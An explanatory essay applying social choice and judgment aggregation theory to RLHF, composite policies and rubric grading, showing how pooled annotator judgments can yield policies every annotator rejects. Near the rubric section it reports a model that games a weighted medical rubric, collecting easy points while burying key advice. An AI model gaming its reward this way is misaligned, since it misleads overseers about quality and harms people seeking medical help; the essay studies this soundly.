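# Can a policy assembled from many annotators' best parts be one nobody endorses?

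## How a policy is built from many people's judgments, and what endorsement means

In artificial intelligence, a *policy* is a rule that determines what an agent does in each situation. Developers of chatbots, robots and software agents mostly train this rule instead of writing it by hand. Much of the training material comes from *annotators*, people who demonstrate a task, rate finished work or choose between two candidate answers. Large systems learn from many annotators, who disagree with one another and see only small pieces of what the system will later do. The result is a *composite policy*, whose parts come from different people.

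Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how individual preferences become collective decisions, has old examples of well-supported parts that add up to an absurd whole. The question is whether a trained policy could similarly contradict itself, or do something every contributor would reject, even though each part had good support.

### From comparisons to a policy

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains the basic vocabulary with a thermostat meant to keep a room at 70°F. The situation is the current temperature, and the possible actions are heater on and heater off. One policy is to turn the heater on whenever the room is below 70°F. A *reward* is a number for how good an action or situation is. In this example, it is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. A *trajectory* is the sequence of situations and actions in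 one run, such as 65°F, on, 67°F, on. Training starts with a policy that switches the heater on and off at random and, over many runs, shifts it toward whatever earns more total reward.

Nobody can write down such a reward for "a good answer to a medical question", so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a learned one. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks the process into four steps. First, annotators rank a language model's outputs. Where several annotators have ranked the same output, developers combine their rankings, for instance by majority. The developers then fit a *reward model*, a function that gives any output a score. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely.

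The usual way to fit the reward model assumes that the chance of an annotator preferring response y to response y′ depends only on the gap between their scores, r(y) and r(y′):

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′)))

If the data held only these two responses, a 50–50 split would give them equal scores, and a 73–27 split would put the winner about one point ahead. That 73 per cent might come from people who all lean slightly towards the winner, or from a majority who firmly prefer it and a minority who firmly prefer the other response. The formula has a single r for everybody, so both cases lead to the same scores.

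This matters because annotators differ. The PRISM project, cited in *Hidden Consensus* (2026), found that preferences about model behaviour varied with the person and the context among 1,500 participants from 75 countries. When the disagreement is real, fitting one score is also a way of combining preferences, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out, and it fixes trade-offs between people by a rule nobody openly chose. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) warns that naive ways of combining judgments can produce circular preferences or contradictory conclusions.

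### Where the parts come from

When annotators' comparisons are pooled, the parts that make up the policy are answers to different prompts. Lambert explains that standard RLHF for chatbots gives each complete response one score, and that the response does not determine the next prompt. An annotator can therefore weigh everything within a single answer, but nobody compares whole policies, which cover all prompts.

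Developers can also collect votes on separate criteria, for example by having annotators score helpfulness, humour and toxicity one at a time. Conitzer and colleagues sketch a version in which people justify their rankings by choosing principles from a fixed menu. The system learns to rate responses on each principle alone, then learns to combine the ratings, so it treats each principle as a voter. Developers already use something similar in rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a language model often writes. Lambert reproduces one for a request about five mysterious artifacts for a museum exhibit. Its ten items include hard rules, such as including exactly five artifacts, and softer principles, such as avoiding needless detail. Coyne recommends splitting annotation into "separable dimensions", which is sensible if the dimensions are separable, but in the example below they are not.

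A policy can combine several advisers' judgments one step at a time. In each new situation, every adviser assigns values to the available actions, a rule combines those values, and the agent acts. A related practice, now common in industry, is to train specialist models for different domains and then train one final model to learn all their skills. By Lambert's count, Kimi K3 drew on nine specialists and Nemotron 3 Ultra on more than ten. Because the specialists are models rather than annotators, this practice is analogous to the problem but not a direct instance of it.

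*Graph-Assisted Stitching for Offline Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2025) defines *stitching* as joining segments of different recorded trajectories into trajectories that the data did not contain. If one recording shows the way from the door to the stairs and another shows the way from the stairs to the roof, an agent can learn to get from the door to the roof. Researchers want this ability because a collection of recordings may not include any one run that completes the whole task.

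### "Collect, then publish"

Suppose an agent has to prepare a report in two steps, first gathering material and then handing over the result. Annotator A favours collecting personal data, which makes the report more useful, and then delivering it encrypted. Annotator B favours collecting no personal data and then publishing the report openly, so that anyone can check it. Both plans are reasonable. There are four possible combinations, and the two annotators rank them like this (1 is best):

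| First step | Second step | A's rank | B's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect personal data | Deliver encrypted | 1 | 3 |
| Collect none | Deliver encrypted | 2 | 2 |
| Collect none | Publish openly | 3 | 1 |
| Collect personal data | Publish openly | 4 | 4 |

If the policy takes its first step from A and its second from B, the agent collects people's personal data and puts it on the open web, which both annotators rank last. The reverse combination, "collect none, then deliver encrypted", is a fair compromise that both rank second.

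Scoring each step separately hides this. Suppose annotators A and B each rate the steps of their own plan out of ten. A gives a 9 to collecting and a 6 to encryption, a routine precaution. B gives a 6 to collecting nothing and a 9 to open publication. A system that keeps the higher-rated option at each step will collect and publish, for a total of 18, while each original plan totals 15. The worst of the four combinations therefore gets the highest score. This happens because A's 9 was for collecting *when encryption follows*, and A would rather collect nothing if publication follows.

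Preferences are *separable* when what a person wants for one part does not depend on how the other parts turn out. *Cubic Preferences and the Character Admissibility Problem* (2018) gives a non-separable example, a voter who supports a property tax increase only if a plan to improve the roads also passes. In the report example, A wants encryption whatever happened before, and B wants no personal data whatever comes after. But A's wish to collect and B's wish to publish are conditional, and those are the two that the bad splice copies.

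Not every training method would produce this result. If A and B compared complete runs, both would rank "collect, then publish" last, and a reward model fitted to complete runs would be trained on those rankings. A stitching method joins recordings at situations that look alike, so the result depends largely on how it describes a situation. If the description includes the personal data the agent now holds, B's recording contains no matching point, but if it includes only "report drafted", the two recordings match there and the method could splice them into "collect, then publish".

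An ordinary majority vote would not produce the example either, since A and B would tie on both steps. More generally, suppose a combination has two parts and people vote for the parts of their favourite combination. If more than half back one option on each part, the two majorities must share at least one person, whose first choice is the winning combination. It can still be a very bad result for everyone else. Xia, Lang and Ying, in *Sequential voting rules and multiple elections paradoxes*, describe five voters deciding whether to build a swimming pool and whether to build a tennis court. Two want only the pool, two want only the court, and the fifth wants both. Each project passes by three votes to two, so the town builds both, which the first four voters rank last.

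With three parts, there may not be even one satisfied voter. In *A Problem with Referendums*, Dean Lacy and Emerson Niou (2000) construct a three-issue vote in which every voter ranks the winning combination last. Their general point is that majority rule can select such an outcome when some voters have nonseparable preferences.

### What "nobody endorses it" can mean

Annotators in these processes judge answers, criteria or runs. They usually don't get to review the finished policy and accept or reject it, so any claim that they do or don't endorse it is an inference from smaller judgments.

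Even the smaller judgments may not express endorsement. Coyne distinguishes three roles an annotator may have. First, an annotator may extend the developers' judgments to cases the developers have no time for. OpenAI's InstructGPT project worked this way. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they counted it against applicants whose labels agreed with theirs less than 75 per cent of the time. Second, an annotator may supply evidence, either about a fact or about what the community thinks. Third, an annotator may have some authority as a member of a group that works like a small legislature, whose choices count because of whom it represents. A click resembles a vote only in this third role. An InstructGPT annotator who marked a response as better was recording, in part, what the company would want, and may have personally disliked the response.

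Suppose, though, that the contributors' own views are known. A composite policy can still fail to have their endorsement in four quite different ways:

- It is *incoherent* if its parts contradict one another or defeat one another's purpose.
- It is *unmatched* if it coincides with no contributor's own full view or first choice.
- It is *rejected by all* if it does something that every contributor judges should not be done.
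- It is *Pareto-dominated* if every contributor prefers one and the same other available policy, and *weakly* so if some are indifferent and at least one prefers the alternative.

Whether a policy built from many annotators' best parts can be one that nobody endorses depends on what "nobody endorses" means. If it means "nobody's first choice", it may apply to any decent compromise, but it is a far more serious criticism if it means that everyone rejects the policy.

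A policy can easily be unmatched. Even the natural compromise between A and B, "Collect none, then deliver encrypted", is unmatched. Xia and colleagues mention a three-part case that arises by plain majority. In a chatbot version of it, three annotators decide whether the chatbot's answers should cite sources, carry a warning and end with a follow-up question. Each wants exactly two of these, and each leaves out a different one. Every feature wins two to one, so the chatbot does all three, which no annotator asked for. We can't tell from the votes alone whether each annotator finds the extra feature a small nuisance or one of them cannot stand it.

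Whether people reject a policy depends on where they draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable options, which a ranking does not show. If, in the table, A finds only A's own plan acceptable and B only B's own, then everyone rejects "Collect none, then deliver encrypted", although both still rank it second. It is not Pareto-dominated, because the only option A likes better is one that B likes less. If both instead find their top two options acceptable, everyone consents to the same policy, even though the rankings have not changed. Ordinary comparison data can therefore show that a policy is Pareto-dominated, but not that everyone rejects it. To learn that, developers need something like the approval and disapproval votes that Conitzer and colleagues list among the possible forms of feedback.

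Domination can be as mild as being unmatched. If every annotator is happy with two drafts but prefers the shorter one, an agent that delivers the longer draft has a Pareto-dominated policy that every annotator is still happy with. Domination matters because it can be avoided without making anyone worse off. Halpern and colleagues define a corresponding requirement for reward models, called unanimity, under which a response that every annotator prefers to another must get the higher score. "Collect, then publish" violates unanimity as badly as possible, since all three alternatives are better for both A and B.

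Yet "collect, then publish" is coherent, since its two steps fit together well enough that a data broker might choose them on purpose. A policy can also be incoherent without being dominated. For example, a strict annotator might want a chatbot to decline two wordings of the same legal question, while a permissive one wants it to answer both. If the strict annotator judges only the first wording and the permissive one only the second, the chatbot learns to decline the first and answer the second. This policy treats the same question inconsistently and matches neither annotator's view. Still, the strict annotator may prefer it to answering both, and the permissive one may prefer it to declining both, in which case neither consistent policy dominates it.

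*The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (Grandi, 2014) defines this kind of failure in general terms for yes-or-no judgments. A paradox occurs when every individual's judgments meet a condition that any rational set of judgments must meet, such as "treat the two wordings alike", but the combined judgments do not. In the chatbot case, one could blame the division of labour, because the majority judgments would have been consistent if the same people had judged both wordings. But the doctrinal paradox, in which majorities accept each premise of an argument while a majority rejects its conclusion, can arise even when everyone judges all the premises and the conclusion.

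## Proofs about yes-or-no judgments

### Three judges and a contract

The legal theorists Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager found the doctrinal paradox in courts where several judges sit together. Their standard example is a suit for breach of contract. Under the law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. Three judges see the case like this:

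| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge applies the law correctly. The defendant goes free if the court votes on the verdict, but has to pay if it votes on the two issues and applies the law to the results. Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, points out that voting on the verdict respects the judges' final views, while voting on the issues gives the court a rationale for its decision. *Logics for modelling collective attitudes* (2017) finds the same pattern in a US Supreme Court case, Arizona v. Fulminante, which turned partly on whether a confession had been coerced. Legal scholars have not settled which method a court should use. *A general method for deciding about logically constrained issues* (2010) quotes Kornhauser and Sager's remark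 that there was "no clear understanding of how a court should proceed".

The philosopher Philip Pettit saw that the problem can also arise outside courts. It doesn't depend on which propositions count as premises and which as the conclusion. Majorities accept "valid", "breach" and "not liable", and everyone accepts the legal rule, but these four propositions cannot all be true. Pettit called this the discursive dilemma. A group can run into it by settling one question at a time. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to raise defence spending. In September it must vote on cutting other spending, and its earlier votes already bear on the answer.

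### A deletion that every annotator forbids

At least one judge in the contract case agrees that the defendant is liable. With a third condition, even that supporter can disappear. Suppose an agent may delete a file only if the file is a duplicate, a backup exists and the owner consents. Three annotators accept this rule but disagree about the facts:

| | Duplicate? | Backup exists? | Owner consents? | Delete? |
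|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A | no | yes | yes | no |
| Annotator B | yes | no | yes | no |
| Annotator C | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

An agent that takes a majority vote on each condition and then applies the rule will delete the file, even though all three annotators forbid it. List and Pettit give a table with the same structure, in which three workers decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Majorities agree that the danger is serious, the device would work and the loss is bearable, yet no worker wants to give up the rise.

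Every annotator rejects the deletion. If the annotators care only about what happens to the file, the deletion is also Pareto-dominated, because everyone would rather keep the file. It is still coherent, because the agent accepts three conditions and acts on them exactly as the agreed rule requires. The agent would be incoherent only if it also adopted the majority's answer in the last column.

Requiring a larger majority only partly solves the problem. If n annotators each deny a different one of n conditions, every condition has the support of (n−1)/n of the annotators, but nobody would permit the deletion. That support is 67 per cent with three annotators and three conditions, 90 per cent with ten of each, and 99 per cent with a hundred. A threshold of 95 per cent fails once there are 21 of each. Any fixed threshold short of unanimity fails if there can be enough annotators and conditions.

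*The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational* (Nehring, 2005) shows that a threshold strictly above 1 − 1/K is enough if the number of conditions stays at K. If every condition passes, fewer than 1/K of the annotators deny each one. Even if no annotator denies more than one, the K groups of deniers together cannot include everybody, so at least one annotator accepts every condition and would permit the deletion. For a panel of three facing three or more conditions, this threshold requires unanimity.

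High thresholds also cause problems when a rule requires only one of several conditions. Suppose an agent must alert its operator if *any* of ten warning signs is present. Ten annotators each see a different sign, so all ten want the alert, but each sign gets only one vote in ten. No sign passes a majority vote or a stricter one, so the operator isn't alerted unless a single vote is enough to count a sign as present. Nehring shows that no single set of thresholds can protect unanimous verdicts under both "all of these" and "any of these" rules when there are more than two conditions.

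### List and Pettit's theorem

List and Pettit proved that no method of combining answers can avoid the contradiction if it has to meet four requirements. They consider a group of at least two people who judge propositions including P, Q, "P and Q" and "not both P and Q".

- *Universal domain.* The method must work for every possible combination of individual judgments, as long as each person's own judgments are rational.
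- *Anonymity.* If people swap their sets of judgments with one another, the result stays the same.
- *Systematicity.* The group's answer on a proposition depends only on the individual answers on that proposition, and it depends on them in the same way for every proposition.
- *Rational output.* The group's judgments are complete (it accepts each proposition or its negation), consistent (it never accepts both) and deductively closed (it accepts whatever follows from what it accepts).

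A person's judgments count as rational if they are complete, consistent and deductively closed too.

Anonymity and systematicity together mean that only the number of supporters matters, so if two propositions have equally many supporters, the group must accept both or neither. Suppose a group has an odd number of members, at least three. The first person accepts both P and Q, the second accepts only P, and the third accepts only Q. Of the remaining people, half accept both and half accept neither. In a group of five, P, Q and "not both P and Q" then have three supporters each. The group must therefore accept all three or none.

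If the group accepts P, Q and "not both", it contradicts itself. If it accepts none of them, completeness forces it to accept "P and Q", because it has not accepted "not both". But P follows from "P and Q", and the group has not accepted P. Either way, it breaks a requirement. For an even number of people, List and Pettit arrange a tie between "P and Q" and "not both", so the group must accept both, which is contradictory, or neither, which violates completeness.

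This argument applies not only to majority rule but also to two-thirds rules, unanimity rules and even a rule that follows the minority. In the group of five, for example, a unanimity rule accepts none of the propositions, so its output is incomplete. A committee may be able to tolerate that, but an agent always does something, even if it only leaves the file alone. When an agent's set of judgments is incomplete, somebody else, usually the developer, has chosen what happens by default.

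List and Pettit consider systematicity the most debatable of their conditions on the method. A court that votes on the issues and derives its verdict from the results violates systematicity, because it treats "liable" differently from "valid". Methods like this avoid the impossibility result, but each gives up one of the conditions.

### Which sets of questions force a dictator

A set of propositions is *minimally inconsistent* if it is inconsistent but removing any one member would make it consistent. List (2009), in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, explains that majority voting can produce inconsistent judgments when the questions include a minimally inconsistent set of three or more propositions. In the contract case, given the legal rule, "valid", "breach" and "not liable" form such a set. If all the conflicts are between pairs, an odd-numbered group can safely vote by majority.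 Any two majorities share at least one member, so the group could accept two contradictory propositions only if that person accepted both.

The result that Mongin calls the "canonical theorem" goes beyond majority voting. It drops anonymity and weakens systematicity to *independence*. Under independence, the group's answer on each proposition still depends only on the individual answers on that proposition, but the voting rule may differ between propositions. The theorem adds *unanimity preservation*, which requires the group to accept whatever everyone accepts, and still requires universal domain and a complete, consistent output. For certain sets of questions, the only methods that meet all these requirements are dictatorships, in which one fixed person's judgments always become the group's.

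The questions must have two properties. First, they must be *path-connected*, which means that a chain of inferences can link any proposition to any other. Each step may use different helping propositions from the set, but these must be compatible with that step's premise and also with the denial of its conclusion. Suppose the judges in the contract case also vote on the legal rule. If the contract was not valid but the defendant is liable, the legal rule must be false. If the legal rule is false and the defendant is *not* liable, the contract must have been valid. These two steps lead from "the contract was not valid" to its own negation.

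The questions must also be *even-number negatable*, a much weaker requirement. This means that negating two members of some minimally inconsistent set makes it consistent. For example, "valid", "breach", "the legal rule holds" and "not liable" cannot all be true, but "not valid" and "no breach" are consistent with the other two.

Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe first proved the theorem with an extra requirement, monotonicity, under which additional support never hurts a proposition. Elad Dokow and Ron Holzman showed that even-number negatability makes this requirement unnecessary, and Franz Dietrich and Christian List also proved that the two properties are enough to force a dictator. If the questions lack either property and there are three or more people, some non-dictatorial method meets all the requirements.

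List sketches why a dictator appears. A coalition is *winning* for a proposition if the group accepts the proposition whenever exactly that coalition supports it.

1. Suppose a coalition wins on p, and p leads to q with the help of some other propositions. Let the coalition accept p and q, let everyone else reject both, and let everyone accept the helping propositions. The group accepts p and the helping propositions, so it must accept q, which only the coalition supports. The coalition therefore wins on q too.
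2. Because chains of such inferences link all the propositions, the same coalitions win on every one of them.
3. Even-number negatability ensures that a winning coalition still wins when more people join it.
4. If two coalitions win, the people who belong to both also form a winning coalition.
5. Repeating the fourth step shows that at least one person belongs to every winning coalition. Any coalition without this person loses. Since the group must accept each proposition or its negation, every coalition with this person wins, and that makes the person a dictator.

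The fourth step uses the doctrinal paradox. Suppose judges 1 and 3 form a winning coalition, and so do judges 2 and 3. In the contract case, the court accepts "valid" because judges 1 and 3 support it, and "breach" because judges 2 and 3 do. Everyone accepts the legal rule, so the court must also accept "liable", which only judge 3 supports. Judge 3 therefore wins alone on "liable", and by the second step on everything else. Dietrich and List used the same method to derive a version of Arrow's theorem about rankings, by treating "x is better than y" as a yes-or-no judgment.

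The result depends heavily on whether the judges also vote on the legal rule. Mongin shows that if they take the rule for granted, the questions are no longer path-connected. A chain still leads from "not valid" to "not liable" and then to "no breach", but no chain leads back to "valid". Annotators are usually in this position when developers write the rule and ask only whether its conditions hold. A method without a dictator then exists. It accepts each of "duplicate", "backup exists", "owner consents" and "delete" only if every annotator accepts it, and otherwise accepts its negation. The method is consistent, but it gives every annotator a veto over every deletion. It satisfies independence but not systematicity, because it treats "backup exists" differently from "no backup exists".

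### When reasons override a unanimous verdict

A group could also vote only on the reasons, or premises, and use the agreed rule to derive its conclusions. This would guarantee consistent judgments, but the group might do what nobody wants, as the deletion example shows. Dietrich and Mongin (2010), in *The premiss-based approach to judgment aggregation*, study this method with the added requirement that the group adopt any unanimous judgment, on conclusions as well as premises. They find that dictatorship is again the only solution when the premises are closely enough connected.

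Nehring's premises, by contrast, are logically independent. The group votes on each separately, respects unanimity on each, and never lets additional support count against a premise. Nehring asks whether such a group can guarantee that it will never overturn a unanimous verdict.

A suitable threshold works for rules of the form "all of these" or "any of these". It also works for rules that nest the two forms, though the thresholds can become more extreme. Nehring gives a nested rule with six conditions that needs at least one threshold of 90 per cent or more, whereas six conditions joined by a plain "and" need about 83 per cent.

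When a rule counts conditions, it is usually impossible to guarantee that combining annotators' votes on each criterion will preserve a unanimous verdict. Suppose an answer passes if it meets at least two of four criteria: accurate, clear, complete and polite. Annotator A finds it accurate and clear, B finds it accurate and complete, and C finds it accurate and polite. All three would pass it, but a system that takes a majority vote on each criterion would fail it, because only "accurate" has a majority. Requiring only one vote per criterion can cause the opposite error. If A finds another answer only clear, B only complete and C only polite, all three would fail it, but the system would credit it with three criteria and pass it.

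Nehring's general result for "at least L of K conditions" explains why. The average threshold must be at least 1 − 1/L to avoid accepting what everyone rejects, and at most 1/(K − L + 1) to avoid rejecting what everyone accepts. For two out of three, both limits equal one half, so majority voting works. For two out of four, the threshold would have to be at least one half and at most one third, which is impossible. With four or more conditions, and L strictly between 1 and K, only a dictatorship avoids both errors. The same holds for any decision that depends on five or more conditions, none of which is necessary or sufficient by itself, as long as meeting a further condition never counts against a positive decision.

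Dividing the conditions among specialists makes the problem worse. Suppose A alone decides whether the file is a duplicate, and B alone decides whether a backup exists. A thinks the file is a duplicate without a backup, and B thinks it has a backup but is not a duplicate. Both would keep it, but the agent may delete it because A says yes on duplication and B says yes on the backup. Nehring proves that such conflicts are possible whenever two conditions have no judge in common. They can also occur when everyone votes on every condition but specialists' votes count more on their own subject, if the weights change which coalitions win.

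The same problem can arise when people give probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. Nehring gives the example of two partners who share the profits of an investment that pays back ten times the stake if two independent events both happen. One partner gives the first event a 90 per cent chance and the second 10 per cent, and the other partner has the numbers the other way round. Each puts the chance of success at 9 per cent and expects a loss. But if they average their estimates for each event, they get 50 per cent for both, which makes the chance of success 25 per cent, and they invest. A geometric average would avoid the problem in this case, because it gives 30 per cent for each event and so a 9 per cent chance of success.

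For more complicated decisions, no way of averaging annotators' estimates guarantees a decision that at least one of them supports. Suppose six faults are grouped into three pairs, and an agent should shut a machine down if it is likely that both faults in at least one pair will occur. Each of three annotators gives two of the faults a 90 per cent chance and the other four a 10 per cent chance, and treats the faults as independent. If each annotator's two likely faults form a pair, a different pair for each annotator, then all three put the chance of a dangerous pair at about 81 per cent. If each annotator's likely faults belong to different pairs, all three put it at about 18 per cent. In both cases, the estimates can be distributed so that every fault gets one of 90 per cent and two of 10 per cent. A method that pools the estimates fault by fault, and ignores who gave them, loses the information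 about which high estimates came from the same person, so it must reach the same decision in both cases. If the threshold for a shutdown is 50 per cent, that decision overrules all three annotators in one of the cases.

Nehring does not think overruling everybody is always wrong. The objection to doing so is strong when the members are deciding about their own shared interests, and weaker when they are jointly responsible for a decision about someone else.

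### From judgments to policies

None of these theorems is about agents, but they translate fairly directly. If each proposition has the form "do this in that situation", a complete set of judgments is a policy, and the logical links between propositions become constraints on which actions may go together. Grandi's general definition of a paradox already has this form. The annotators don't have to be judging facts, since List notes that accepting a proposition can mean wanting it to be true.

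Suppose an agent manages a server. In various situations it might open a port to the outside, turn off logging or admit guest accounts. Any two of these are tolerable, but all three together leave the server exposed. Three annotators each have a policy that permits two of the actions and forbids one, and each forbids a different one. Each action is then permitted by two votes to one, and the agent exposes the server. The votes are the same as for the chatbot with three optional features, where the composite policy simply matched no annotator's. Here it also breaks a constraint that every annotator's policy respects.

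If the constraint had linked only two actions, as "never both collect personal data and publish openly" does, majority voting could not have violated it. The two majorities would share at least one annotator, who would have to approve both actions and so violate the constraint too.

Adding options can also create a three-way link. If an agent must choose exactly one of three actions and three annotators each want a different one, they will reject every action two to one when they vote yes or no on each. Developers avoid this by comparing the actions with one another instead of voting on each separately, which gives up independence.

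The theorems apply as proved if every annotator has a complete policy, the choices are yes-or-no, and the method combines the policies one situation at a time. Ordinary training doesn't meet all of these conditions. Annotators judge different fragments, and a neural network generalizes across situations, so a label for one prompt can change its behaviour on another, which violates independence. These theorems therefore don't prove that such a network must contradict itself, though its training doesn't guarantee that it won't. If no constraint links the situations, as with a recipe request and a question about tax, a majority policy can't contradict itself.

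### What carries over to rubrics

Rubrics do not always fit these proofs, because some of their criteria are not yes-or-no. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), a criterion may describe several levels of performance, and in *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), graders rate every response on a scale for every item. Often a single language model does all the judging, so there is no group. Rubric grading is closer to the court's situation when several people assess the same answer. For *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three experts judged each of 100 samples, both overall and by criterion. A majority of such a panel could prefer one answer overall while majorities on the separate criteria favored the other.

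The criteria are often logically connected, as the theorems assume. In *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example that a response should get less credit for using evidence if its facts are wrong. Most systems add up the points regardless. Lv and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a reward that discounts points whose prerequisites are missing, and it averaged 72.6 on three benchmarks, compared with 66.4 under plain addition. Cancelling those points entirely gave an average of only 64.0, which the researchers attribute to errors in the judge's individual scores.

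List and Pettit's theorem does not apply to rubrics that end in a sum, because its requirement of rational output does not carry over to them. A court must not hold that a defendant is both liable and not liable, but a total score of 7 out of 10 cannot contradict anything. Nehring's question still applies, because an answer can pass on its total score even if everyone would fail it.

Whether this can happen depends on how the annotators reach their verdicts. Suppose they grade each criterion on a scale, add up the grades with the same weights, and use the same pass mark. Then the average of their totals equals the total of their average grades. If every annotator's total is below the pass mark, the total of the average grades is too, so averaging cannot overturn a unanimous verdict. Rounding the grades to majority votes on each criterion can overturn one.

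The protection also disappears if the annotators think that doing well on other criteria cannot make up for some failures. Suppose three annotators grade an answer on three essential criteria as (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Each annotator sees a complete failure on one criterion and would reject the answer. But every criterion averages two thirds, so a system that requires at least 0.6 on each will accept it. This example has the same structure as the deletion example, with average grades in place of votes.

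Such essential criteria are common in medical advice. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports an experiment in which a language model learned from a weighted sum of yes-or-no medical criteria. Its score on the kind of rubric it trained on rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria, written by physicians to test whether the answer gets the key decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The model had learned to collect points for easy advice while missing or burying the advice that mattered. In reply to "My baby has a fever", it wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. This failure came from scoring connected criteria as if they were separate, not from disagreement between annotators, so it is not a case of the doctrinal paradox.

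The same experiment tested a partial remedy, which grouped the unchanged criteria and gave credit for a group only if every criterion in it held. This recovered about a third of the loss. The method is straightforward with one judge, but with several annotators the result depends on what they vote on. If they vote on each criterion and the system then checks whether the whole group holds, it can give credit that every annotator would refuse, just as the agent deleted the file. If each annotator first decides whether the whole group holds and they vote on that, the group gets no credit when they all refuse it.

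## Votes taken part by part: proofs and real ballots

A court can contradict itself in the contract case because the law links the questions. But separate votes can also go badly when nothing links the questions and every voter knows what they want on each.

### A winner with no votes

Suppose three people vote yes (Y) or no (N) on three proposals, and their ballots are YYN, YNY and NYY. Each proposal passes by two votes to one, so the outcome is YYY, which nobody voted for. In *The paradox of multiple elections*, Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour (1998) call it a paradox when the winning combination gets the fewest votes or ties for the fewest.

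Here YYY ties with four other combinations at zero votes, but with 13 voters it can be the only one with none. If three people vote for each of YYN, YNY and NYY, and one person votes for each of the four combinations with two or more Ns, every proposal passes by seven to six. With four proposals, the most popular ballot can even be the exact opposite of the outcome. If two people vote for each of YYYN, YYNY, YNYY and NYYY, and three vote for NNNN, all four proposals pass by six to five.

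Brams and colleagues show that voting on each proposal separately is equivalent to a scoring system in which each voter gives a combination one point for every proposal on which it matches their ballot and subtracts one for every mismatch. The combination with the most points is always the one the separate majorities elect. For the ballots YYN, YNY and NYY, the outcome YYY gets a net point from each voter, so it scores 3. YYN gets three points from its own supporter but loses one from each of the others, so it scores 1. This scoring system is a kind of *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores an option by how often voters prefer it to the other options.

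The scoring system treats all proposals as equally important to everyone. If they are, YYY is a good compromise. It can't be Pareto-dominated, because an alternative that every voter preferred would have a higher score.

### Three majorities and a unanimous loss

Now suppose each voter cares most about the proposal they want to defeat. Getting their way on it is worth 3 to them, and getting their way on each of the other two is worth 1.

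| | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 | Proposal 3 | Value of YYY | Value of NNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | wants Y (1) | wants Y (1) | wants N (3) | 2 | 3 |
| Voter 2 | wants Y (1) | wants N (3) | wants Y (1) | 2 | 3 |
| Voter 3 | wants N (3) | wants Y (1) | wants Y (1) | 2 | 3 |

The ballots are the same as before, and Y still wins every proposal by two to one. But all three voters prefer NNN to YYY, so YYY is Pareto-dominated. Each proposal that passes gives 1 to two voters and takes 3 from the third. Once all three have passed, each voter has gained 2 and lost 3, a net loss of 1.

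The three annotators choosing features for a chatbot cast these same ballots. If each dislikes the one unwanted feature more than they like the other two together, they would all prefer a chatbot with none of the features. Asking them to weight their votes by how much each feature matters to them would show whether this is so.

The preferences in the table are separable, unlike those behind "collect, then publish". Voter 1, for example, wants proposal 1 to pass whatever happens to the other two. An alternative can still be better for everyone because the voters disagree about which proposal is most important. If they all gave the proposals the same weights, even unequal ones such as 1, 1 and 3, each majority decision would increase the group's total satisfaction, so no alternative could be better for everyone.

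As with the deletion rule, larger majorities don't remove the danger. Ten voters can pass each of ten proposals by nine to one, yet all prefer that the whole set fail. This happens when each voter opposes a different proposal and cares more about it than about the other nine combined.

### Why other voting rules don't help

Benoît and Kornhauser give a similar example with a sheriff, a judge and a fire chief in *Only a Dictatorship is Efficient or Neutral* (2009). Each winner has two thirds of the vote, and each voter backed two of the three winners, yet all the voters may prefer the three losers. They prove that almost no rule for filling the seats separately can avoid such results.

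Their theorem covers elections for several seats, each with its own candidates. A *seat-by-seat* rule chooses the winner of each seat using only the voters' rankings of the candidates for that seat. A rule is *efficient* if it never elects a Pareto-dominated set of winners. The theorem assumes that voters report their rankings honestly and may have any separable preferences without ties. If there are at least three seats with at least two candidates each, or two seats, one of which has at least three candidates, the only efficient seat-by-seat rule is a dictatorship, in which one voter's favourites win every seat.

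The theorem applies even if the rule treats voters unequally or works differently for different seats, so it also rules out weighted votes, supermajorities and panels of specialists. Suppose annotator A decides how an agent handles privacy, and annotator B decides how it handles spending. They disagree on both, but A cares more about spending and B cares more about privacy. Each gets their way on the subject they care less about, so both would prefer to swap roles.

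The proof constructs such swaps as follows. Suppose everyone prefers candidate A to candidate B for every seat. An efficient rule must then elect A to every seat. For each seat, let the voters switch from A to B one by one, in a fixed order, until B wins. The voter whose switch changes the result is the *pivot* for that seat.

Suppose seat 1 has an earlier pivot than seat 2, and the switching stops when B has won seat 1 but A still holds seat 2. Those who have switched want B for both seats, and the rest want A for both, so everyone has won one seat and lost the other. If those who have switched care more about seat 2, and the rest care more about seat 1, everyone would prefer A for seat 1 and B for seat 2. The rule still elects the opposite pair, because the separate rankings don't show which seat matters more to each voter.

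If the same voter is the pivot for every seat but isn't a dictator, that voter's favourite must sometimes lose some seat, say seat 3. Benoît and Kornhauser arrange seats 1 and 2 so that the pivot wins both and everyone else wins one and loses one. They then reverse both results and give seat 3 to the pivot's favourite. The pivot prefers this outcome if seat 3 matters more to them than seats 1 and 2 together. Everyone else loses the seat they had won and wins the one they had lost, and they can all prefer the new outcome if they care enough about the seat they gain.

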